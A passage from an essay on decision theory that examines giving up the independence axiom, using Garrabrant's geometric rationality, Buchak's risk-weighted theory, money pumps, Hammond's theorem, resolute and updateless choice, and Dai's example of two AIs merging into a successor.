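where both expectations use the probabilities in L. An agent is geometrically rational if there are some utility functions and weights for which it always ranks lotteries by this value. If the two weights are equal, the value is the square root of the product of the expected utilities, so the agent ranks lotteries by that product, as Nash's bargaining rule does when the fallbacks are zero.

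This definition is weaker than the standard one, in that more agents meet it. An expected utility maximizer with bounded utilities meets it, because we can put all the weight on a single utility function, and the average of one number is that number. But so do some agents who are not expected utility maximizers. Suppose each child has a utility of 1 for getting the treat and 0 otherwise. Giving it to either child has a value of √(1 × 0) = 0, while a fair toss has a value of √(½ × ½) = ½. Garrabrant accepted that agents like this violate independence, and rejected the axiom. He thought his definition wasn't good enough to be final, and offered it only to make the argument concrete.

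The order of the two averages matters. If the agent first took the geometric average of the children's utilities in each final outcome and then averaged over the outcomes, it would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer with an unusual utility function, and it would value the toss at 0. The agent prefers to toss because it first calculates each child's expected utility from the whole lottery, and then takes the geometric average.

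Epstein and Segal had derived similar rules from axioms thirty years earlier. They kept Harsanyi's strong Pareto condition and his assumption that individuals maximize expected utility, but replaced independence at the group level with two other conditions:

- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, then in any mixture of them it doesn't matter which gets the larger share. Giving Abigail a 1/3 chance and Benjamin 2/3 is as good as the reverse.
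- Randomization preference: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, but one member strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second, then a fair toss between them is strictly better than either.

They proved that, given continuity, a group meets these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities that rises with each member's utility and favours balance between them. For two people with expected utilities u₁ and u₂, one family of such functions is

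k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where k is at least 0 and less than 1. Giving the treat to one child scores k, and the fair toss scores (1 + k)/2, which is always higher. As k approaches 1, the advantage of tossing disappears and the ranking approaches Harsanyi's sum. If k is 0, the ranking is Garrabrant's with equal weights. With three or more principals, his product is no longer quadratic and violates mixture symmetry, so the two proposals separate. But both show that an agent can give up independence and still follow a definite rule.

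### Atlanta, Boston and perhaps California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes. If it doesn't, they will go to Atlanta, because the plan as a whole is already very good for Bob.

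Both plans contain the same 80% chance of California, so by the independence axiom that chance should not affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston. Garrabrant gave no utilities, but we can reproduce the pattern by setting the utility of California to 0.3 for Alice and 1 for Bob, and taking the utilities of the other cities from the first two rows of this table.

| Option | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
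|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.302 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.273 |

The product depends on proportional gains and losses. When California is impossible, choosing Atlanta over Boston doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's by almost two thirds. When California is likely, choosing Atlanta as the fallback raises Alice's expected utility by a fifth and lowers Bob's by only a thirteenth. With these figures, Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California is above about 19%. An agent that added up the utilities would always choose Boston, which has the higher total both when California is impossible (0.85 to 0.80) and when it is likely (1.21 to 1.20).

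The couple can also strictly prefer a gamble to both of its possible results. If California is impossible but they can toss a weighted coin, their best option is a coin that picks Atlanta two times in seven. This gamble scores about 0.174, compared with 0.165 for Boston.

The rule depends on where each utility scale starts, which is a weakness. If we subtract 0.3 from all of Alice's utilities and 0.2 from all of Bob's, each person's worst city is worth 0. Atlanta and Boston then both have a product of 0, and the couple no longer prefers Boston. A shift like this changes nothing in standard decision theory. Garrabrant's rule needs a meaningful zero for each person, such as the utility they would get if the couple separated.

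An orthodox successor can carry out the couple's plan. Suppose that, before hearing about the job, the couple delegates the decision to a successor that maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, with 0.7 on Alice's utility and 0.3 on Bob's. This successor values California at 0.51, Atlanta at 0.48 and Boston at 0.375, so it strictly prefers to go to California if it can and to Atlanta if it can't. Any weight on Alice between about 0.54 and 0.73 has the same effect.

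The difference appears only in other situations. If California had never been possible, the same successor would still choose Atlanta, but the couple would choose Boston. The example therefore doesn't support Dai's premise that rational principals would refuse every orthodox successor. It supports a different argument for his conclusion, which is that a reasonable agent might follow one rule in every situation and violate independence by doing so. Garrabrant thought an individual could sensibly treat different kinds of preferences in this way too. Whether the couple really has preferences of its own is a separate question, as is whether someone could exploit it after the offer falls through.

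### Describing the outcomes more finely

A defender of the axioms can reply, as the philosopher John Broome did to Diamond in 1991, that these examples describe the outcomes too coarsely. If a fair procedure is valuable, the outcome's description should include it. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Abigail is simply given the treat". Suppose the mother values the treat at 1 if she gives it to one of the children without a toss, and at 1.1 if she tosses for it. The toss has an expected utility of 1.1, so she prefers it without violating independence. She also has no reason to toss again when Benjamin asks, because the treat already counts as fairly won.

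A reader of Garrabrant's proposal replied in the same way about the couple, giving them a utility function that matches Bob's utilities if he gets the offer and Alice's if he doesn't. The couple is then an ordinary expected utility maximizer that chooses California after an offer and Atlanta otherwise. This utility function resembles the coin-dependent goal of the successor and the state-dependent utility in Critch's theorem.

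However, where Garrabrant's couple goes after Bob doesn't get the job depends on how likely the offer was. If the chance was 80%, they go to Atlanta. If it was only 10%, they go to Boston, although the same thing happened in both cases. The description therefore has to include the chance itself, as in "Atlanta after losing an offer that had an 80% chance".

Some philosophers accept this. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, extends Jeffrey's decision theory so that the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that a chance of a good is itself a good, with diminishing marginal value. For example, a 50% chance of the treat might be worth 0.7 of a treat to each child. Tossing the coin would then produce 1.4 in total, while giving the treat to one child without a toss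 would produce 1. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe a preference for the coin toss as a violation of State Dominance or to put the chances into the outcomes.

The diminishing value of chances can't explain why Dai's AIs want a coin toss. An AI that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and cares only about whether it reaches its threshold, values a 50% chance of success exactly half as much as success. But Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a planner who wants to spread chances equally, regardless of how the individuals value them. A successor AI could have that concern even if neither of its principals did.

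### Where redescription has to stop

If outcomes may include the lotteries they came from, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Suppose an agent scores lotteries by any rule, however foolish, and V(L) is its score for lottery L. We can describe each prize in L as "this prize, from lottery L" and give it a utility of V(L). Every prize in L then has the same utility, so the expected utility of L is also V(L), and the agent maximizes expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that their own theory may be too permissive unless we add constraints.

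Broome illustrated this danger with a man called Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, so he is ranking two different ways of staying at home. This distinction removes the circle, but the same kind of distinction would remove any other circle too.

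Broome offered two ways to limit the move. We could count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but require the agent to be indifferent between them unless some difference makes a preference rational. Either way, we have to decide which preferences are rational in themselves, which the standard theory avoids doing. This would be awkward for Dai's argument, since an AI that wants only paperclips counts as rational only because the theory is neutral about goals.

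The philosopher James Dreier suggested a milder test, in which Maurice only has to care about the difference. He passes if he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering, although he could never face that choice. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason seems as good as Maurice's, but it gives her no reason to pass Dreier's test. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent, and that we need a separate theory to determine when it does.

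Finer descriptions of fair lotteries also create impossible options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to preferences among all lotteries over the agent's outcomes, including the lottery that gives "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" for certain. But if Abigail is certain to get the treat, there was no fair toss. For the theorem to apply to her, the mother would have to rank such contradictory options.

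For a merger, we can limit how finely we distinguish outcomes without a general theory of good reasons, by counting two outcomes as different only if at least one principal cares about the difference. If Benjamin resents going without the treat when he never had a chance of it, then the fairness of the procedure is part of the outcome, and his mother's preference for tossing a coin satisfies independence. But neither the paperclip AI nor the staple AI cares how the universe came to be full of paperclips or staples. By this standard, a successor that strictly prefers the toss for its fairness violates independence. The couple also violates it, unless Alice or Bob cares how likely California was.

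A looser limit would require only that we fix the descriptions in advance and use the same ones for every decision. This would allow a successor whose designers had written the result of a particular coin toss into its utility function. The axioms would still constrain that successor, because its other choices could violate them. But this limit wouldn't usefully reconcile Garrabrant's rule with the independence axiom. To assign a utility to "Atlanta after losing an offer that had an 80% chance", we would first need to apply the geometric formula to the whole lottery. The redescribed choices would then satisfy the axiom only in name, because the formula would still determine them.

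### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Others besides Garrabrant have proposed dropping independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities. In a prominent response to the challenge from risk aversion, Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) argues that expected utility theory neglects a component of instrumental rationality. Besides deciding how much they want each outcome and how likely it is, agents have to decide how much weight to give a chance of doing better against the risk of doing worse.

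Her theory represents this attitude by a function r, which rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If a lottery gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's utility. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst and adds each successive improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

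This allows a pattern of choices described by the economist Maurice Allais, which the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* defends as rational. Most people prefer a million euros for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Like Gustafsson's case of the millions, this pattern violates independence. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million, the sure million is worth 1 and the first gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.990. In the second pair, the 10% chance of five million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.020 and the 11% chance of one million is worth 0.11² ≈ 0.012.

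The theory doesn't allow the mother's preference, though. Because r(½) can't be more than 1, a coin toss between two sure outcomes can't be worth more than the better one. If the outcomes are equally good, there is no improvement for r(½) to multiply, so the toss is worth exactly as much as either. Bradley and Stefánsson point out more generally that Buchak's theory implies State Dominance. A planner who uses the theory to compare social outcomes therefore can't prefer a fair toss to both of its possible results, unless the outcomes include the chances people had.

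An agent can like a mixture less than either of its parts when at least one part is itself risky. With r(p) = p², for example, an agent is indifferent between a sure utility of 0.25 and an even chance of 1 or 0, but it values a fair toss between these two options at only 0.1875. An agent whose r is convex, meaning that r gets steeper as the probability rises, never strictly prefers a mixture to both parts.

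In Buchak's theory, an agent that is drawn to risk can prefer a mixture of two options to either option alone. If its risk function is r(p) = √p, it is indifferent between a sure utility of 0.5 and a 25% chance of utility 1 (and otherwise 0), but it values a fair coin toss between the two at about 0.57. The theory permits this kind of preference only if at least one of the options is risky and r is not convex. The preference comes from a taste for long shots and has nothing to do with fairness.

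Diamond's preference is harder to justify if the two patients have this kind of risk aversion. In Bradley and Stefánsson's example, r(p) = p² for both patients, so half a chance of the kidney is worth a quarter of a kidney to each. The toss is then worth half a kidney in total, and a planner who adds up the patients' prospects will avoid it. A planner will favour the toss only if they are more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk.

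Dai's two AIs would bargain in the same way whatever their attitudes to risk. Each cares only about reaching its threshold, so under any risk function r that strictly increases with probability, it prefers the option with the higher chance of success. With r(p) = p², the staple AI values the 0.425 chance it would get from the fair coin at about 0.18 and the 0.3 chance it would get from war at 0.09, so it still accepts the coin. But if the AIs built a successor that applied Buchak's theory to the sum of their utilities, it would always make paperclips, as the orthodox successor would, and the staple AI would refuse to merge.

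## Can such a successor be exploited?

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them will end up worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson begins with a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the candidate likes better. After three swaps, the candidate is back on the original contract and $60 poorer.

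A series of trades like this is a money pump. A candidate who looked ahead could escape this one by refusing the first swap, so Gustafsson relies only on pumps that work against agents who know every offer in advance. One such pump works against a successor that strictly prefers a coin toss to either possible result.

### A pump against a successor that prefers to toss

Suppose a successor ranks lotteries by the product of its two principals' expected utilities. It can carry out plan P, which mainly serves the first principal, or plan S, which mainly serves the second.

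| Option | First principal | Second principal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| S | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Fair toss between P and S | 5.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| The same toss, minus a fee of half a util each | 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

The successor starts with the toss, free of charge. If the coin lands heads, it will carry out P, and if it lands tails, S. It knows that the following will happen:

1. Before the toss, an outsider offers to go away in return for a fee that costs each principal half a util.
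2. If the successor refuses, the coin lands. On heads, the successor carries out P and the outsider makes no further offer.
3. On tails, the outsider offers to replace S with P for nothing.

We can work out what the successor does by reasoning backward from its last choice. On tails it would accept the swap, because P scores 18 and S scores 16. So if it refuses to pay the fee, it ends up with P however the coin lands, which scores 18. Paying the fee scores 22.5, so it pays. But it could have kept the toss without paying by refusing both offers, and each principal would have had half a util more whether the coin landed heads or tails.

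The same tree works against any agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. Here A and C are both P, and B is S. If the successor liked P and S equally, it would have no reason to accept the swap. Gustafsson solves this problem by having the coin give a slightly worse version of S on tails. The successor then prefers P to that version but still prefers the toss to P, so the pump works.

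This step assumes that the successor minds when an option gets worse, but the product-ranking successor in Dai's paperclip case doesn't always mind. Once paperclips are no longer possible, the product is 0 whether staples have an 85% chance of success or a 5% chance. The successor also may not follow the coin's result. After the coin lands on staples, making staples scores 0 and tossing again scores about 0.19. If the successor considers only what is still possible, it will keep tossing, even if every toss uses up some of its resources.

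A successor might never meet an outsider who makes these offers. Gustafsson deals with this by assuming that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation. That assumption is reasonable for a requirement of rationality, but it matters less to principals deciding what to build. They would want to know how likely the successor is to meet such an outsider and how much it would lose.

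### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond showed that the problem doesn't depend on the details of one tree. His *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) derives the independence axiom from two requirements on an agent's behavior in decision trees. The agent must follow through on its plans, and at each point it must judge its options only by what is still possible.

The main step uses a decision tree in which chance yields C with probability 1 − p and otherwise lets the agent choose between A and B. If the agent gets to choose, C is no longer possible, so it chooses as it would if A and B had been its only options from the start. Suppose it chooses A. Before chance acts, its two plans amount to the lotteries pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. Since the agent follows through on its plans and will carry out the first, it must have favoured the first from the start.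 An agent that favours A over B must therefore favour the mixture with A over the mixture with B, whatever C and p are.

Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language account of the 1988 paper, written by an AI model, in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. Hammond called the account a very good summary of the most important parts. According to it, the theorem also assumes that the agent's rule covers every finite tree and always allows at least one option. Together, these premises imply completeness, transitivity, independence and a restricted version of the sure thing principle. If the agent's choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximizes expected utility.

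The theorem needs one more premise, state-independence, to give the agent a single utility function for every state. Dai's stronger case depends on violating only that premise. Critch's successor, which tries both Red's guess and Blue's, has state-dependent utilities, but it never wants to depart from its original policy, so the money pump for violations of independence can't exploit it. Only a successor that values the toss itself could be exploited this way.

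Hammond later presented the result as a theory of regret in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). He borrowed an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio that raises the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Buying it would be a mistake he could foresee, unlike a bad result from a sensible gamble. Hammond proved that an agent can avoid such mistakes in every finite decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a version of the sure thing principle.

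Hammond contrasts this with a broader definition from Gilboa, under which a person's behaviour is irrational if they would want to change it after seeing an analysis of their choices. An agent that studied the pump, understood what it might lose and still wanted to keep its preference for fair tosses would be rational by Gilboa's definition and irrational by Hammond's.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

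An agent that violates independence needs a way to handle conflicts between its plans and its later preferences. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, without considering whether it will carry it out. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually follow. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh. The three agents behave as follows in the tree with the fee and the swap.

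| Way of choosing | The fee | The swap on tails | First principal expects | Second principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses | Accepts | 9 | 2 |
| Sophisticated | Pays | Gets no offer | 5 | 4.5 |
| Resolute | Refuses | Refuses | 5.5 | 5 |

The naive successor pays nothing here, but it loses the fair toss it had planned, and the second principal gets only 2 utils. Other offers would make it pay fees as well. Suppose it starts with P for certain, and an outsider charges each principal a tenth of a util to exchange P for the toss. The successor pays, because the toss scores about 26.5 and P scores 18. If the coin lands tails, the outsider offers to sell P back for another tenth of a util each. The successor pays again, because P minus both fees scores about 15.8 and S minus one fee scores about 15.0. It ends up with P, which it already had, after paying one fee if the coin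 lands heads or two if it lands tails.

A sophisticated successor would refuse the first of these trades because it knows it would buy P back on tails. It keeps its money but misses a coin toss it would have paid for. In the original tree, it pays the outsider only to protect its plan from its own later choice.

The resolute successor gets the coin toss without paying for it. Its drawback is that if the coin lands tails, it carries out S even though P scores higher among the remaining options.

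### Should an agent stick to its plan?

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The case for it starts from the losses in the table. By the successor's own ranking at the outset, the resolute plan scores 27.5, the sophisticated one 22.5 and the naive one 18. If the objection to violating independence is that the agent does worse by its own standards, the objection doesn't apply to an agent that sticks to its plan. People often keep commitments that were worth making but have since become burdensome, and few would call that irrational.

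Gustafsson replies that resolute choice stops sounding plausible once we ask what the agent wants when it has to stick to the plan. Suppose the coin has landed tails. If the successor still prefers P, all things considered, and carries out S anyway, it acts against its own preference. The successor is now choosing only between S and P, so a defender doesn't answer this objection by saying that following the plan is still better than never having adopted it.

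Perhaps adopting the plan changes the successor's preferences, so that on tails it now prefers S. The pump then fails, but only because the successor has given up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. Or perhaps adopting the plan leaves the successor unable to depart from it, as Odysseus could not steer towards the Sirens once tied to the mast. In that case the tree left out the option of binding oneself at the start. If we add that option at a high enough cost, the successor will not bind itself, and the original problem returns.

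The successor might instead care about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson grants that this would change the outcomes, since "S as planned" would differ from "S". But he thinks that caring about a past plan for its own sake, once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply, is as irrational as caring about sunk costs. A weaker policy of keeping to the plan unless one prefers to depart from it would not help, because the successor prefers P.

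These objections depend on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that an agent should not judge its options at a given point by parts of the tree it can no longer reach. A successor that values fair chances rejects this principle. Even after the coin lands tails, it takes into account that heads was possible, because that possibility gave the first principal its chance. The pump therefore assumes much of what is in dispute, so it can't be a neutral test of such a successor.

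In a merger, the reasons for following the coin also don't lapse as they might for an individual, because the second principal handed over its resources in return for an even chance of S. If the coin lands tails, that contribution is more like a debt than a sunk cost. But the principals can design the successor to want to carry out S on tails, as the paperclip and staple AIs could with their coin. So resolute choice is useful to the principals, but in this tree they can get the same behaviour from an orthodox successor.

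### Choosing a policy without updating

Dai (2009) came to a related idea from a different puzzle in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, which asks what happens when an agent is unsure of its own location in the world. In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works.

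Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. You and the copy are in the same position, so you will press the same button. If you both press A, there is a 50% chance that one of you is protected, and the same is true of B. If you both press C, one of you is certain to be protected. Yet from inside the room, C looks like a coin toss between A and B, and preferring a coin toss to both of its possible results violates independence.

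Dai thought the axiom makes sense when the probabilities are about which possible world is real, because only one is, and what would have happened in the others can't matter. But two locations in the same world are both real, and what happens at one can affect how much the outcome at the other matters. For example, we can't assign a utility to "I receive vaccine A" without knowing what the copy receives. If we instead describe the consequences for both people, the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision.

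In the comments, Vladimir Nesov argued that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty. He proposed that an agent should make one global decision by choosing a whole strategy, and derive each action from it. Dai later recalled that this discussion informed his first account of updateless decision theory, which he wrote two months afterwards. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose the best policy. When it observes something, it does what the policy prescribes instead of discarding the possibilities that the observation has ruled out and choosing again.

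Commenters discuss a standard test called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. One commenter objected that once the coin has landed tails, the game is over, and paying can't earn money in a possibility that didn't happen. An agent that updates on the result of the toss would agree and keep the $100.

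This looks like resolute choice, and it would protect the successor from the pump. A successor that ranked policies by the product of its principals' expected utilities would choose the policy of tossing the coin and following it, and would refuse both the fee and the swap. Garrabrant's couple refuse to pay to exchange Atlanta for Boston for the same reason. But people disagree about whether updateless agents violate independence. *On The Independence Axiom* holds that they do, and draws on Garrabrant's view that utility theory tacitly assumes an agent stops caring about possibilities it has ruled out. A commenter replied that such an agent only seems to violate independence when we look at its actions one by one, and that its choice of policy can satisfy the axiom.

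The commenter is right about counterfactual mugging. Independence applies when two lotteries share a common part, and here they don't, because on heads an agent gets $10,000 if it would have paid on tails and nothing otherwise. The vaccine case works the same way, because choosing a button determines what happens in both rooms. In both cases, an agent can rank policies by expected utility and still do what the updateless theory recommends.

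The successor that ranks policies by a product, by contrast, prefers the policy of tossing to always carrying out P and to always carrying out S, so it violates independence even among policies. Being updateless lets it act on that preference without being pumped, but doesn't give it a reason to have the preference. Dai's first account of the theory used expected utility, although he called this a temporary placeholder where the uncertainty is about mathematics. In 2026 he said that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open.

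### Independence as a fifth postulate

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that decision theory remains consistent without the independence axiom, as geometry does without Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove that postulate from Euclid's others before János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found that geometry is consistent without it. The post also argues that Hammond's theorem allows an agent to violate independence without being exploited. An agent that follows through on its plans and considers only what is still possible must satisfy independence, but an agent can also avoid money pumps by following through on its plans while taking into account what is no longer possible.

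The post's main example comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, which recommends maximizing how fast one's own wealth grows over time. Suppose a repeated bet adds 50% to your wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. If you stake everything each time, your expected wealth rises by 5% per round. But one win and one loss together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long series you will almost certainly be ruined. For bets that multiply wealth, the growth rule amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. For bets that add or subtract fixed amounts, it amounts to maximizing expected wealth. The post concludes that how gambles should be ranked depends on the process they belong to, which the independence axiom forbids. It also concludes that an agent who follows the growth rule is resolute and so can't be money-pumped.

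Several commenters doubted that this agent violates independence. One noted that an ordinary expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of its final wealth would also bet cautiously when bets multiply its wealth, and would care less about risk when bets are small and additive. The post's author answered that the two agents still differ, because an agent following the growth rule is entirely risk-neutral in additive bets. The commenter replied that the difference matters only when a bet is large compared with the agent's wealth, and that being risk-neutral about such bets risks ruin. Another commenter noted that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans. To show that the growth rule involves resolute choice, the post would need a case in which the agent keeps to its plan even though a fresh evaluation favours departing from it.

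The same commenter pointed out that the post's defence of the choices Allais described actually supports the opposite choices. According to the post, a large safety net makes it reasonable to take more risk with the rest of a gamble. But in Allais's first pair, both options include an 89% chance of a million euros, and people play safe. In the second pair, that safety net is gone, and people take the risk.

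The post also claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. Thornley objected that they sometimes pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing all the offers in advance, and that this counts as being pumped on the usual definition. The successor that pays the fee is an example. The author agreed and added a correction.

Another commenter tried to show that a sophisticated chooser could lose everything. In the example, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in a desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $100 on reaching the city. A traveller who knows that they won't pay once they are safe will die in the desert, so they would give almost anything for a small reward that made paying worthwhile. Someone could sell them this reward, then announce a slightly larger reward for not paying, then sell them a remedy for that, and so on.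 The reply was that the traveller loses so much only by repeatedly mispredicting what will happen next, and that repeated mistakes of this kind would ruin any agent.

Thornley also pressed Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice. The post's author replied that a growth-maximizing agent neither acts against its preferences nor changes them, because at every point it cares about the whole course of its wealth. This reply works if the agent has no separate preference about what remains. But a commenter thought it strange to condemn money pumps for wasting money and then accept a rule that can make an agent pass up the better of its available options.

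The comparison with geometry supports the modest claim that preferences can be consistent without satisfying independence, and Garrabrant, Buchak, and Epstein and Segal all give definite rules that do without it. Consistency was enough to settle the mathematical question about parallels, but the question about rationality is whether an agent has good reason to accept the disadvantages of giving up independence.

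### Losing without an outsider

Some rules that value fairness can make everyone worse off even if no outsider makes an offer. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2022) examines ex ante prioritarianism, a rule based on the idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The rule takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, and adds up the results. If the function is a logarithm, the rule ranks lotteries in the same order as the product of the expectations does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

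Suppose a planner who follows the logarithmic version will choose for Alice and Bob after a fair coin lands. On heads, the planner can give them 10 each, or 14 to Alice and 7 to Bob. On tails, the planner can give them 10 each, or 7 to Alice and 14 to Bob. Since 10 × 10 = 100 and 14 × 7 = 98, the planner chooses equality either way, and each person gets 10. If the planner were going to choose the unequal option either way, each person's expected amount before the toss would be 10.5. By following the rule, the planner gives both people worse prospects than they could have had.

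Gustafsson proves that a case like this exists whichever function the rule uses. Applying the function to people's final well-being instead of their expectations yields an orthodox expected utility maximizer, but one that would refuse to swap Alice's sure 10 for an even chance of 14 or 7, even if she wanted the gamble and it affected nobody else. A planner who added up well-being would avoid both problems, since 14 + 7 is more than 10 + 10.

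A resolute planner would also avoid the loss by choosing the best plan before the toss and keeping to it. Gustafsson objects that this gives one moment special authority for no good reason. The first point in a decision tree is first only because we chose to start the tree there. If we use the first choice each decision maker ever faced, then Alice, who decides if the coin lands heads, and Bob, who decides if it lands tails, would still choose equality. If we use the beginning of time, we need expectations for people who might never have existed.

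Two AIs that merge have a better answer, because they sign their agreement at a particular moment, when both exist and have definite expectations, and they give up their resources based on those expectations. Gustafsson also objects that if the coin lands heads, the resolute planner knowingly benefits Alice at Bob's expense, although the rule was supposed to favour whoever is worse off. This objection is serious for a moral theory but weaker against a bargain, since Bob accepted the risk in return for the same advantage on tails.

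### When exploitation helps

Economists don't usually worry when a group behaves like an agent that someone can exploit with a money pump. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, Hanson (2001) argues that the standard exploitation arguments apply to groups as well as individuals, and that they prove very little about groups.

Suppose two AIs each own 10 units of a material. A unit is worth 1 util to its owner and 2 to the other AI, but the two can't arrange a trade. A broker swaps the materials and keeps 2 units from each side. Each AI had 10 units worth 10 utils and now has 8 units worth 16. If we treat the pair as a single agent, it has given the broker 4 units for a swap it could have made itself for nothing. But both members are better off. Hanson points out that many towns work hard to attract businesses that will "exploit" them in this way.

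Something similar happens when members of a group disagree about facts. A bookmaker could sell Red and Blue each a ticket that pays $1 if its guess about the safe is right, for 80 cents. The bookmaker collects $1.60 and pays out at most $1, so the pair is certain to lose at least 60 cents. Yet each of them expects to gain 10 cents, because each is 90% sure of its own guess. (As with the duel, at least one of them must be badly wrong.)

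Hanson notes that outsiders can't make such profits once the members have made all the trades and bets they want among themselves, because the group then acts towards outsiders like a single rational agent. Middlemen help bring this about by taking a share of the gains. "Exploitation" therefore tends to make groups more rational, and he concludes that avoiding it can't be the main reason to be rational. He suggests extending the same tolerance to individuals, since it isn't clear that coordinating the parts of one mind is much easier than coordinating several minds. People may care so much about consistency in individuals because it is a sign of mental ability.

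This weakens the loose version of the defence, on which an agent must be irrational if an outsider can make a sure profit from it. It doesn't defeat Gustafsson's version. Hanson's groups pay the broker because trading directly would cost them more, so they get something they couldn't have had for free. The successor that pays the fee gets only the outsider's promise to leave it alone. It could have kept the toss by refusing both offers, and paying leaves each principal half a util worse off. A merged AI also has less of an excuse than Hanson's groups, because Dai recommended merging to remove bargaining costs.

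But the principals should compare this loss with the results of the other successors they could build. A successor that maximizes the plain sum of their utilities would always carry out P, since 9 + 2 is more than 2 + 8. If the second principal expects 3 utils without a merger, it will refuse that successor, which gives it 2. It would accept the successor that pays the fee, because that one gives it 4.5, and the first principal would accept it too if it expects less than 5 on its own. A successor that an outsider is certain to exploit can therefore be acceptable to both principals when the orthodox sum-maximizer is not. They would do even better by tossing the coin themselves and then building an ordinary maximizer for the winning plan, which gives them 5.5 and 5 and leaves no later preference for an outsider to exploit.

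## Does being rationally adopted make an agent rational?

A successor can be worth building even if an outsider is certain to exploit it, but being worth building doesn't make it rational. Dai links the two with his third premise, that if rational agents would knowingly adopt a successor, we can't rule it out as irrational. He didn't defend this premise, but philosophers had been debating a similar one about people who change their own dispositions since the 1970s.

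### The man who drugs himself

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a counterexample based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open a safe full of gold and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he doesn't. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since he is now unlikely to write down the number plate.

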